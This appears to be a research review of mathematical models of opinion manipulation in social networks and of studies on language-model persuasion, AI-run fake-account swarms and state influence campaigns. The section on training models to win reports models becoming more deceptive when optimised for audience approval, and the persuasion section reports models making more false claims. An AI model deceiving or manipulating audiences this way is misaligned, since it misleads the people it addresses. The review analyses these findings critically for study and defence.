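In the models of competing marketers, no opinion is more accurate than another. A customer who switches from one soft drink to its rival hasn't made a mistake, and the equations are the same whether or not the advertisements are honest. A model of manipulation needs a true state of the world, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and agents who have some evidence about it. It also needs a source whose aim or identity the agents don't know, because they could discount a message if they knew the sender wanted to mislead them.

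Agents who reason perfectly would change their minds less the more they suspected a sender of dishonesty, which limits how far anyone can deceive them. Most models of manipulation therefore use agents who average what they hear.

### Forceful agents

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, define the truth as the average of everyone's initial opinions. Each agent holds a small part of the evidence, and the group finds the truth if it gives every initial opinion equal weight. Agents meet in pairs, and both usually move to the midpoint between their opinions, which leaves the group's average unchanged. A forceful agent sometimes changes the other's opinion without changing its own.

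Even forceful agents listen occasionally, so the group always reaches a consensus. Its value depends on who happens to meet whom, but on average it is a weighted average of the first opinions. Without forceful agents, each of the n weights is 1/n. With them, the straight-line distance between the list of weights and this equal division is at most

F/(ng).

Here F measures total forceful influence. For each pair of agents, it multiplies the chance that one seeks out the other by the chance that the second then influences the first without changing its own opinion, and adds up the results. The spectral gap, g, measures how quickly opinions mix. It is small when a network has a bottleneck, such as a single link between two communities.

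In an example from the paper, agents 1, 2 and 3 know each other, as do agents 4, 5 and 6, and the only link between the groups joins agents 3 and 4. When agent 4 seeks out agent 3, agent 3 replaces agent 4's opinion with its own half the time. Agents 1, 2 and 3 then have weights of 0.21 each, and the other three have weights of 0.125 each. If the first group starts with opinions of 1 and the second with opinions of 0, the truth is 0.5 but the expected consensus is 0.625.

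Agents 1 and 2 gain as much influence as agent 3, although neither talks to agent 4. Members of their group tend to agree with each other, so agent 3 passes on the group's opinion as well as its own. If agent 2 is the forceful agent instead, and influences only agent 1, agent 2's weight rises to 0.20 and agent 1's falls to 0.14. The other weights don't change, and the expected consensus between the two groups stays at 0.5.

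The bound is very loose in such a small network. In the first case it gives a distance of 1.06, more than any set of weights could produce, while the actual distance is 0.10. The bound is more useful for large networks. If g stays above some fixed level as the network grows, the number of forceful agents is fixed, and each has limited influence, then their effect on the consensus shrinks to zero.

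This reassuring result holds only if forceful agents sometimes listen to others. One who never listened would eventually win over the whole network, like an unopposed marketer with a fixed opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues also leave out deliberate deception. Their forceful agents may be wrong, but none knowingly argues for a falsehood.

### A hidden marketer with a budget

*When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) models a marketer who spreads a falsehood. Ordinary agents receive news that is right more often than not, and the marketer pays to send false news to some of them. These agents can't tell the marketer's news from the rest. Informed agents know the truth and never change their minds. From here on, an opinion of 1 means complete belief in the falsehood and 0 complete belief in the truth.

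Each ordinary agent applies Bayes' rule only to its own news. Suppose an agent receives ten honest news items a week, of which eight are right and two are wrong. The agent's reading of the news still converges to the truth if the marketer adds fewer than six false items a week, but converges to complete belief in the falsehood if the marketer adds more than six.

The agent then averages this reading with its neighbours' opinions, giving the reading a fixed weight. In the long run, the opinions satisfy an equation like Friedkin and Johnsen's, with the agent's reading of the news in place of its initial opinion. An agent acts on the falsehood if its opinion exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

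Mostagir and colleagues show that agents who put moderate weight on their own news can be easier to manipulate than agents who rely on it heavily. For example, suppose one informed agent and ten ordinary agents sit in a circle, and each listens to the one before it. An agent acts on the falsehood if its opinion is above 0.2. The marketer earns 1 for each agent who does so and pays 1.5 for each agent it targets.

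| Weight on own news | Targets | Resulting opinions | Agents who act on the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All ten | At most 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | One | 0.50, then 0.25, then 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.9 | One | 0.90, then 0.09 | 1 |

At a weight of 0.01, the informed agent's opinion reaches everyone almost unchanged. At 0.9, people hardly listen to each other, so the marketer would have to pay 1.5 for each person it convinces. The campaign pays for itself only at 0.5, because the target passes the falsehood on to the next person.

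More scepticism about the news can therefore backfire. If everyone in the circle reduced the weight on their own news from 0.9 to 0.5, they would give the marketer a reason to act. This happens only when targeting is expensive. When it costs almost nothing, the marketer can target everybody, and relying less on the news always brings opinions closer to the truth. Even then, a sceptical agent can pick up the falsehood from less sceptical friends.

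Lowering agents' resistance can also reduce the number of victims. In another example from the paper, three ordinary agents and one informed agent form a line, and each target costs between 1 and 1.5. When the threshold is 0.35, the marketer targets two agents and convinces all three. When it is 0.2, targeting one agent is enough to convince two, and convincing the third is no longer worth the cost of a second target.

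The number of informed agents a society needs depends mostly on its network. If everyone listens equally to their own news and to every other agent, and the marketer targets all the ordinary agents, each of them ends up with an opinion of

1/(m + 1),

where m is the number of informed agents. Four informed agents hold everyone else's opinion down to 0.2, whether the network has a hundred members or a million.

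A circle needs many more informed agents than a fully connected network. If each agent gives half its weight to its own news, the opinions of the three agents after an informed one can rise to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88. Suppose agents act on the falsehood only when their opinion is above 0.8, and false news costs the marketer little. One informed agent is then enough to protect the fully connected network, but in the circle every third agent must be informed. Several informed agents in a row protect the agents after them no better than one would.

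Mostagir and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently dense network, a fixed number of informed agents is enough to prevent manipulation, wherever they are. Density depends on how much weight people give each other, not just on how many steps separate them. If half of a population knows the truth but has only one link to the other half, the marketer can manipulate most of the uninformed half, even if everyone is within three steps of everyone else.

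### Senders who never listen

On some platforms, influence runs mostly one way, from accounts with millions of followers to people they don't follow back. Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018), in *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, study groups of senders who influence receivers but are never influenced by them. Each group is certain of its own position. In the long run, the receivers' own observations have no effect on their opinions, so they can end up believing that it is raining while looking at sunshine.

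The senders' control is still limited, because a receiver's opinion is always a mixture of the senders' positions, so receivers never adopt a view that no sender holds. The receivers' links to each other also rule out some mixtures. In one of the paper's examples, receiver B gives a weight of 0.3 to receiver A, 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to receiver C and 0.3 to the senders. One group of senders could promote the falsehood and the other the truth.

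The senders cannot bring the opinions of A, B and C to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. A and C together contribute 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30 to B's opinion. Even if B trusted only the truthful senders, its opinion would settle at 0.30/0.8, or about 0.38, which is above the target of 0.2. Opinions of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 are possible because they are closer together.

If the senders want all receivers to share the same mixed opinion, each receiver must be linked to every sending group or to none. A receiver linked to only one group would move towards that group and away from the common opinion. Receivers reached by fewer sending groups are generally harder to bring to a chosen opinion.

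These results show which opinions are possible if someone can adjust how much each receiver trusts each sending group. Salami and colleagues suggest that advertising or reputation could change this trust. But rival senders would disagree about which opinions to aim for, so competition would produce a much smaller set of opinions.

### An attacker against a defender

The June 2025 game has two rivals, an attacker who wants to move opinions towards a target and a defender who wants to keep them where they started. Their messages spread in a separate layer before opinions change.

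People with similar opinions are more likely to interact, a tendency called homophily, so the network changes as opinions do. One parameter sets how much two people's opinions can differ while they still interact often. At low values, people hear mostly from those who agree with them, and at high values, everyone interacts almost equally with everyone else.

*The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* reports simulations with 3,000 artificial individuals and with a Facebook network of 4,038 people. Opinions have two dimensions. Extreme messages cost the defender four times as much as they cost the attacker, on the assumption that a defender has to appear neutral.

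The attacker does best when people interact over a moderate range. When people interact only with those very close to them, the attacker's message can't travel far. When everyone interacts with everyone, the two messages reach the same people and largely cancel out. At moderate ranges, the attacker concentrates on nearby clusters of people and leaves much of the network to the defender. In the artificial network, the attacker cares about only one of the two dimensions of opinion. It uses the other to position itself close to a dense cluster, which it then moves towards its target.

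Whether fewer links protect people from a falsehood depends on how it reaches them. In the model of Mostagir and colleagues, sparse networks are more vulnerable because the marketer delivers false news directly to its targets, and having few links mainly prevents the truth from spreading. In the attacker–defender game, the attacker relies on the network to carry its message, so fewer links can limit its spread.

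The Facebook results deserve less confidence than the size of the network suggests. The friendships are real, but the opinions are positions that an algorithm assigned to people when it drew the network on a plane. The method also finds only approximate equilibria, and the results for this network fluctuate as the parameter changes. The game doesn't specify which opinions are true. The defender protects people's initial opinions, which could be as wrong as the attacker's target.

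### Attention and reputation

In all these models, agents either trust a source by a fixed amount or can't identify it. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026), agents learn whom to trust. The simulation has 50 agents who talk about one another's honesty. One is a propagandist who never tells the truth but wants a reputation for honesty. The other 49 range from almost completely dishonest to completely honest.

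When an agent hears a statement, it estimates the chance that the statement is honest and updates its opinions of both the speaker and the person under discussion. Lies are detectable 10% of the time. The propagandist praises itself to groups of about five or six agents, while other agents address groups of about three. In private, it flatters dishonest agents, who tend to return the praise.

Kainz and colleagues compare two ways of choosing whom to talk about. In one, ordinary agents prefer people they already know or hear about often. In the other, they choose at random. The simulation produces three types of network: small-world networks of loosely connected groups, ring-like chains with few contacts, and dense networks where agents choose their partners at random. For each combination there were 100 runs of 300 rounds. The propagandist's final reputation, which would be 0 if everyone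 knew the truth, was typically:

| Network | Familiar topics | Random topics |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Often above 0.95 | About 0.1 |
| Ring | Anywhere from below 0.2 to nearly 1 | About 0.2 |
| Dense | 0.5 to 0.95 | About 0.1 |

With familiar topics, an equally dishonest agent without the propagandist's strategy usually has a reputation of about 0.4. The propagandist does better because people who hear about it often choose to talk about it again, and small groups repeatedly confirm each other's good opinion of it.

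With random topics, the propagandist remains as central to the network and takes part in about as many conversations as before, but the other agents also learn about one another and so become better at judging who is reliable. They distrust the propagandist rather than merely losing interest in it, since its reputation is 0.1, while an agent about whom nobody knows anything has a reputation of 0.5.

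Few people would choose their topics at random, but this defence does not need everyone to take part. In small-world networks, the propagandist's reputation falls even when only a quarter of the agents choose this way. Those agents benefit most, but the others benefit too. The effect is weaker in dense networks, and in ring networks the average hardly changes.

A more serious problem is that agents in the simulation discuss only other agents' honesty, so every conversation can teach them something about whom to trust. Reading about gardening as well as vaccines might not have the same effect. Kainz and colleagues also leave out competing propagandists, and they warn that such measures could backfire on topics involving morality or identity.

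### Counter-campaigns

The most direct defence is to answer false messages with true ones. Under the jump rule, true messages have no advantage over false ones, and rivals with equal unit costs leave an agent they both target with an opinion halfway between the truth and the falsehood.

A truthful marketer has an advantage if agents also receive honest news. In the earlier example, eight of an agent's ten weekly news items are right, so up to six false messages have no lasting effect on its reading of the news. If the dishonest marketer sends ten false messages, the truthful marketer needs to add only slightly more than four true ones. Mostagir and colleagues don't include a truthful marketer, but this advantage follows from how their agents count evidence.

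The defender's advantage is limited, since it has to match every false message after the first six. The advantage also depends on how accurate ordinary news is. If only six of the ten items were right, the defender would have to match every false message after the first two, and if five were right, it would have to match all of them.

### Informing the right people

A defender can instead protect particular agents. In the six-agent example, agent 4 is the obvious choice, because if agents 3 and 4 influenced each other equally when they met, every agent's first opinion would again have the same weight. In the model of Mostagir and colleagues, turning an ordinary agent into an informed one both stops that agent from passing on the falsehood and leads it to spread the truth.

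However, the defender has to know the network, at least if it is sparse. In the circle, informing a third of the population is enough if the informed agents are evenly spaced, but not if they are clustered. Education is often clustered, with well-informed people mostly knowing each other. In *Social Inequality and the Spread of Misinformation*, Mostagir and Siderius (2021) study societies where some communities have unrestricted access to informed agents and others don't, and find that the effect of this inequality on misinformation is highly complex.

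Dense networks don't have this problem, but adding links between communities can also help the attacker. In the attacker–defender game, a network in which people hear only from those closest to them becomes more vulnerable as their range of contacts widens, and becomes safer again only when they interact with almost everyone. A platform that added too few links could therefore leave its users worse off than before.

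### Ignoring small differences

A third defence changes how agents update their opinions. Under ordinary averaging, a single bot with a fixed opinion can win over everyone because agents respond to every difference, however small. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent keep its previous opinion if its neighbours' average is within a small distance, ε, of it. Otherwise the agent moves toward the average and stops at distance ε from it.

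For example, let ε be 0.05. An agent at 0.50 whose neighbours average 0.53 doesn't move. If they average 0.70, the agent moves to 0.65.

This small change is enough to contain a bot. Suppose many agents stand in a line, each listening to the people on either side, and all have the correct opinion, 0. A bot in the middle has a fixed opinion of 1. Under the new rule, opinions on each side of the bot settle at

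0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, …

The third agent's opinion of 0.1 raises the average of the fourth agent's neighbours to only 0.05, which the fourth agent ignores. A related rule, which Amir and colleagues call granular DeGroot, restricts opinions to a fixed set of values and rounds each average to the nearest one. If an average is exactly halfway between two values, the agent chooses the one closer to its previous opinion. Rounding to tenths gives the same result in this example.

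In the general theorem, agents start with independent observations whose errors average out to zero. For a suitable ε, any agent far enough from every bot very probably ends up close to the truth. This holds even if agents misperceive their neighbours' opinions by up to 0.9ε. Under ordinary averaging, by contrast, if everyone perceived others' opinions as slightly higher than they were, opinions with no upper limit would rise forever.

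But the rule treats bots and experts alike. If the agent in the middle of the line were informed and everyone else believed the falsehood, the truth would also fade out after three people. The rule therefore conflicts with the strategy of informing a few key agents. Amir and colleagues avoid this problem because their model has no experts. The truth comes from averaging many independent observations, so ignoring a lone dissenter loses very little information.

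The theorem also requires that each agent has a limited number of neighbours and that the number of agents within a given distance grows fairly slowly as the distance increases. A line or a grid meets the second condition, but many social networks probably don't, since a few steps can be enough to reach most of the population. The guarantee doesn't apply to those networks, though the rule might still work there. The guarantee also doesn't help if there are so many bots that everyone is close to one.

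### Where propaganda differs from advertising

The marketers in most of these models take the network as given, but a propagandist can add fake accounts that impersonate people. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, simulate the spread of information in a real network to estimate the harm from such accounts. Fake accounts change the influence weights because they draw attention away from real people.

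This weakens the reassuring result for dense networks. In the fully connected example, four informed agents kept everyone else's opinion down to 0.2. If f fake accounts join, always promote the falsehood and receive as much attention as anyone else, ordinary agents' opinions rise to

(1 + f)/(1 + f + m).

With m = 4, four fake accounts are enough to raise opinions from 0.2 to 0.56, even in a network of a million people. The number of informed agents a dense network needs depends on how many convincing accounts the propagandist can create, and language models may make such accounts cheaper to create. The formula assumes that nobody recognises or removes the fake accounts.

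Being found out also matters more to a propagandist than to an advertiser. People expect a soft-drink firm to praise its own product, but a source that poses as a neighbour or a news outlet may lose all its influence once people learn who runs it. In the simulation by Kainz and colleagues, lies can similarly damage the liar's reputation. In the other models, a source stays equally persuasive however many false messages it sends.

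Some campaigns aim to divide people rather than promote a particular opinion. A propagandist might, for example, move half of them from 0.5 to 0 and the other half to 1. The average opinion would still be 0.5, so a marketer whose payoff depends on the average would count the campaign as a failure.

Confusion is even harder to represent on a single scale. Under the counting rule that Kainz and colleagues use, someone who has counted one honest and one dishonest statement from a source gives it a reputation of 0.5, as does someone who has counted fifty of each. One more dishonest statement lowers the first person's estimate to 0.40 and the second's to 0.495. A campaign that left people as unsure as the first person would make them easy to sway later, even though their opinion would still be 0.5.

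## Campaigns run by language models

Language models can write a marketer's messages, help choose who receives them, or stand in for the audience. The jump rule gives a definite prediction about the first role if cheaper writing lowers a marketer's unit cost.

Take the agent with an influence power of 3 whose opinion rests at the cost-ratio share of 1/3, because advertising costs marketer 1 twice as much as marketer 2. Suppose a language model cuts marketer 1's unit cost to a tenth, and then does the same for marketer 2. Once opinion has settled, each campaign looks like this:

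| Unit costs | Opinion | Units bought | Total spending | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 1.67 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.83 | 3.33 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.17 and 0.17 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.33 and 12.67 | 1.27 | 0.37 and 1.37 |

These figures follow from the model and are not findings about real campaigns. Marketer 1 gains a lot by using a language model first, but marketer 2 then has a strong incentive to use one too. Once it does, opinion returns to 0.33, and the marketers spend almost twice as much as before to keep it there. The agent receives 19 units of advertising per campaign instead of one, and both marketers earn less than they did before either had a language model.

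The unit cost covers everything a marketer pays to get a message to an agent, and writing may be a small part of it. If writing made up a fifth of marketer 1's original cost, free text would lower that cost only to 0.8 and raise opinion only to 0.38. More persuasive messages would also lower the unit cost, since doubling a message's weight for the same money halves the cost per unit of weight. The prediction therefore depends on how persuasive the models' messages are and how much it costs to deliver them.

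### Persuasion in conversation

Persuasiveness is the easier of the two to measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. On average, a persuasive conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

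GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in a conversation than with a 200-word message, so these results probably overstate the effect of a social media post. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added only about 0.4 points.

Information made more difference. Models that had instructions to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But the same instruction made some of the most persuasive models less accurate:

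| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Another language model with web access rated the claims, and its ratings on a sample correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. A marketer who replaced the false claims with true ones might lose little persuasiveness, but could struggle to find enough of them for a weak position.

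The experiments also suggest that rivals could catch up cheaply. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. If such methods spread, it is more realistic to assume that both marketers' costs fall than that only one marketer's do.

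A later set of four experiments compared language models with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Most of the human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. The language models moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of people:

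| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The advantage came largely from speed. The models replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false.

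The AI also led in the fourth experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

For an undecided agent under the jump rule, a 13-point shift corresponds to about 0.35 units of advertising, and the debaters' 8.3 points to about 0.20. Greater persuasiveness alone would therefore cut the cost per unit by a little over 40%. The saving on wages could matter more, because a marketer who uses a language model doesn't have to pay a debater £7 for a typical 14-minute conversation, at £30 an hour.

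Each conversation had only one persuader, so the experiments did not test competing campaigns. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas a marketer would have to find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness.

The effects also faded, so a marketer who wanted a lasting change would have to keep talking to people. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

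### Training a model to win

A firm could go further and train its model on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people with different biographies, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

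With the second method, the trained models beat their untrained versions in all three tasks, by between 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points above an even split. To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o the original description along with each message and asked whether the message misrepresented it. They used similar checks for other harmful content. The shares of messages it flagged, before and after training with the second method, were:

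| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten shares rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The relative increases the paper emphasises can sound larger than they are. Llama's 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The paper's summary pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but Llama achieved that gain with the other training method. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

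Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more sales, so competitive success can't be the whole explanation. The measured rates of deception are also uncertain. In a check by human annotators, GPT-4o wrongly flagged none of ten honest pitches, but ten pitches are too few to reveal an error rate of one in a hundred. That rate would be enough to explain nearly all of the misrepresentation found in Qwen's original pitches.

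Some of the results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still increased. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

A test with real people supports part of the result. They preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This shows that the simulated audience was a good guide to which pitches people like. It doesn't show that people would reward deception, because they judged the pitches without buying or using the products. El and Zou point out that real customers have outside knowledge and might punish a false claim. For example, a customer might return a case that was falsely sold as silicone.

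The experiment also includes less competition than its subject suggests. During training, each model competed only with another version of its own message, so no rival adapted to it. Audience members never talked to one another, so a false claim couldn't spread through a network and nobody could warn a friend about it.

### Coordinated accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that language models could run fake accounts in large, coordinated groups. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

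The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm could make one operator look like many people. The earlier calculation of the harm from fake accounts was based on each one getting as much attention as a real person, which is the hardest part to achieve.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to map social networks, find receptive communities and test many versions of a message. This could make it possible to estimate influence, which the targeting models mostly treat as known. But in the simulation of leaders among 100 agents, perfect targeting raised profit by at most 18% when leaders had ten times the influence of others, so lower costs could matter much more than better targeting.

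The paper presents these harms as conditional, and its own example of an earlier campaign is a reason for caution about predicting them. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this reflects the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It could equally be because most people never see such content, however much of it there is.

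Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, are more sceptical. They reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects of generative AI didn't happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their evidence predates the most recent AI agents, so it can't rule out larger effects now, but it does show that easily generated text was not enough by itself to produce large effects in those elections.

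If both sides used swarms, the jump rule would predict more spending and little change in opinion. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be so even, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. They propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. The aim is to make swarms more expensive, not to stop all of them. In the opening example, if detection raised marketer 1's unit cost from 0.1 back to 0.5, equal to its rival's, opinion would fall from 0.83 to 0.50.

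### Campaigns found in 2026

In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (New York Times, 2026), Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns with AI agents built on Chinese open models. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with very little human help. The reporters called the campaigns crude.

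Other operators used language models mainly for office work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators used the models mostly to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models.

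OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Both therefore seem to have reached people through real employees or real publications rather than through many automated accounts. The operators' claims of success are also somewhat suspect, since they were reporting to people who presumably wanted good news.

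An earlier campaign linked to China, which spread messages against American data centres, did less well. OpenAI found no evidence that its messages spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own activity. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

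These cases are a biased sample. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not what they do with an open model on their own computers, which is how the autonomous campaigns in the New York Times report worked. The number of accounts or posts is also a poor measure of how many people read them, and even the number of readers doesn't show how many changed their minds.

### Language models as the audience

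Researchers also use groups of language models to study how opinions spread. If the models behaved like the agents in Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, a marketer could test a campaign on them before paying for it.

The evidence is mixed on whether DeGroot's rule and Friedkin and Johnsen's rule describe how language models change their opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both rules to conversations among language models and found that they captured the changes in opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that Friedkin and Johnsen's rule could predict later rounds when one model stubbornly promoted a false answer. But *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites work by Yazici and colleagues in which the models didn't reach the consensus that DeGroot's rule predicts.

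The choice of topic may explain part of the disagreement. The first of these experiments used a neutral topic to limit the effect of the models' prior knowledge. On other topics, a model may be drawn towards an opinion it acquired in training. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) calls this opinion an anchor and finds that Friedkin and Johnsen's rule works only for families of models whose anchor matches their initial opinion. In other families, opinions can move outside their initial range, which is impossible if agents only average their neighbours' opinions and their own initial ones.

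For example, suppose every agent starts at 0.5 but gives a tenth of its weight to an anchor of 0.8. Without any advertising, opinions reach 0.70 after ten rounds and eventually settle at 0.80. If marketer 1 tested a campaign on these agents without a control group, it might conclude that the campaign had worked.

Human audiences may have different prior opinions from language models. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites findings that language models' opinions differ from those of many groups in the US, and that models told to argue for one perspective drift back towards their own biases. It also describes an experiment in which networks of models moved towards the scientific consensus and split into camps only when researchers gave them a confirmation bias. Simulating the public with language models could therefore make real people seem easier to inform than they are.

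Some researchers have instead replaced the averaging rules with language models. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* describes Liu and colleagues' OpinioNet, in which language models represent whole communities and respond to outside events as well as to each other. OpinioNet followed opinions on real social media more closely than Friedkin and Johnsen's rule did. But the marketers' problem becomes harder to analyse, because influence power and equilibrium spending no longer have short formulas.

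### Advertising to shopping agents

Some language models make purchases for customers, and researchers have begun to test how these shopping agents respond to advertising. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that agents will use online advertisements when this helps them complete a task, but that banners and pop-ups designed for human viewers are much less effective on agents that read a page's underlying code.

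*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a test environment for measuring how agents respond to prices, ratings, position on the page and sponsorship. According to the summary of its results in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" and favour those the platform endorses.

The jump rule can't represent the first result, because under that rule a marketer's own advertising never makes an agent like the marketer less. If an agent does react that way, the marketer would do better to spend nothing on labelled advertisements and try to win the platform's endorsement instead. The platform could then charge for its endorsement, although agents might eventually distrust an endorsement that anyone could buy as much as they distrust the label.

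Shopping assistants can also advertise to the people who use them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose eBooks. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Participants were substantially more likely to choose a sponsored book when an AI actively promoted it in conversation than when it appeared in ordinary search results. When offered a dollar instead of the book, they weren't significantly less willing to keep it, so the experiments don't show that the persuasion left them worse off.

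If many people use the same assistant, it could become an extremely influential agent. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have an influence power of 1, and advertising costs one marketer 1 per unit and the other 0.5. An influence power of 1 is below the threshold for continued advertising, so the marketers eventually stop advertising to the shoppers. If one assistant chose for all 1,000 and was as easy to persuade as a single shopper, its influence power would be 1,000. Each marketer would spend about 222 per campaign, and together they would spend 44% of the revenue without changing the assistant's choices.

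## How the models compare with measured behaviour

The models make assumptions about how people listen to one another and how they respond to advertising, and most of the evidence tests one kind of assumption at a time. For many people, averaging is a fair description of how they learn from others, but advertising usually has much less effect than the numerical examples so far assume.

### Averaging or reasoning

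Someone who follows Bayes' rule considers where each neighbour's opinion came from to avoid counting the same evidence twice, whereas someone who simply averages opinions can double-count it. To test which model describes people better, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City.

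In groups of seven, participants guessed which of two bags the researchers had chosen. One contained five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other five blue and two yellow. Each participant received a private clue, which had a 5/7 chance of being right, and made a guess. In each later round, participants saw their network neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average, and correct guesses earned money.

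The clearest test uses what the paper calls clans, groups whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. When clan members who follow the majority agree on a wrong answer, they keep confirming each other's mistake. Where Bayesian players would have changed their minds, Indian clans stayed wrong 95% of the time (74 cases) and Mexican clans 30% of the time (33 cases). A statistical model that allows for both types of player estimates that 10% of players in India are Bayesian (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% in Mexico (standard error 18 points). The Mexican share could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%.

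These results don't quite confirm the averaging rule in the marketing models, because participants could name only one bag or the other. With only two choices, averaging means adopting the majority guess among oneself and one's neighbours, so advertising must pass a threshold to have a lasting effect. Suppose four friends all know each other and support marketer 2, and each also knows one outsider who supports marketer 1. If marketer 1 wins over one friend, that friend sees a majority of three to two for marketer 2 and switches back. If it wins over two friends at once, all four see a majority of three to two for marketer 1 and support it.

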